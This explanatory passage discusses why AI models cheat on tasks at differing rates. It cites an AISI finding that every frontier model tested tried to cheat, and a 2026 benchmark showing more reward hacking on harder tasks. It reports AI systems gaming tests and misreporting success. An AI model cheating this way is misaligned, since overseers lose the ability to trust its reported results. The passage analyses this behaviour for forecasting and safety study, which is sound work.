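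Training incentives might explain why models cheat at different rates. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is. But to forecast a particular model's cheating rate from its training incentives, an outsider would need to know which cheats were rewarded and which were caught during training.

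A low cheating rate may also apply only to tasks that the model can solve honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 percent is therefore a good forecast for tasks like Gray Swan's, but probably too low for tasks that the model can't complete without cheating.
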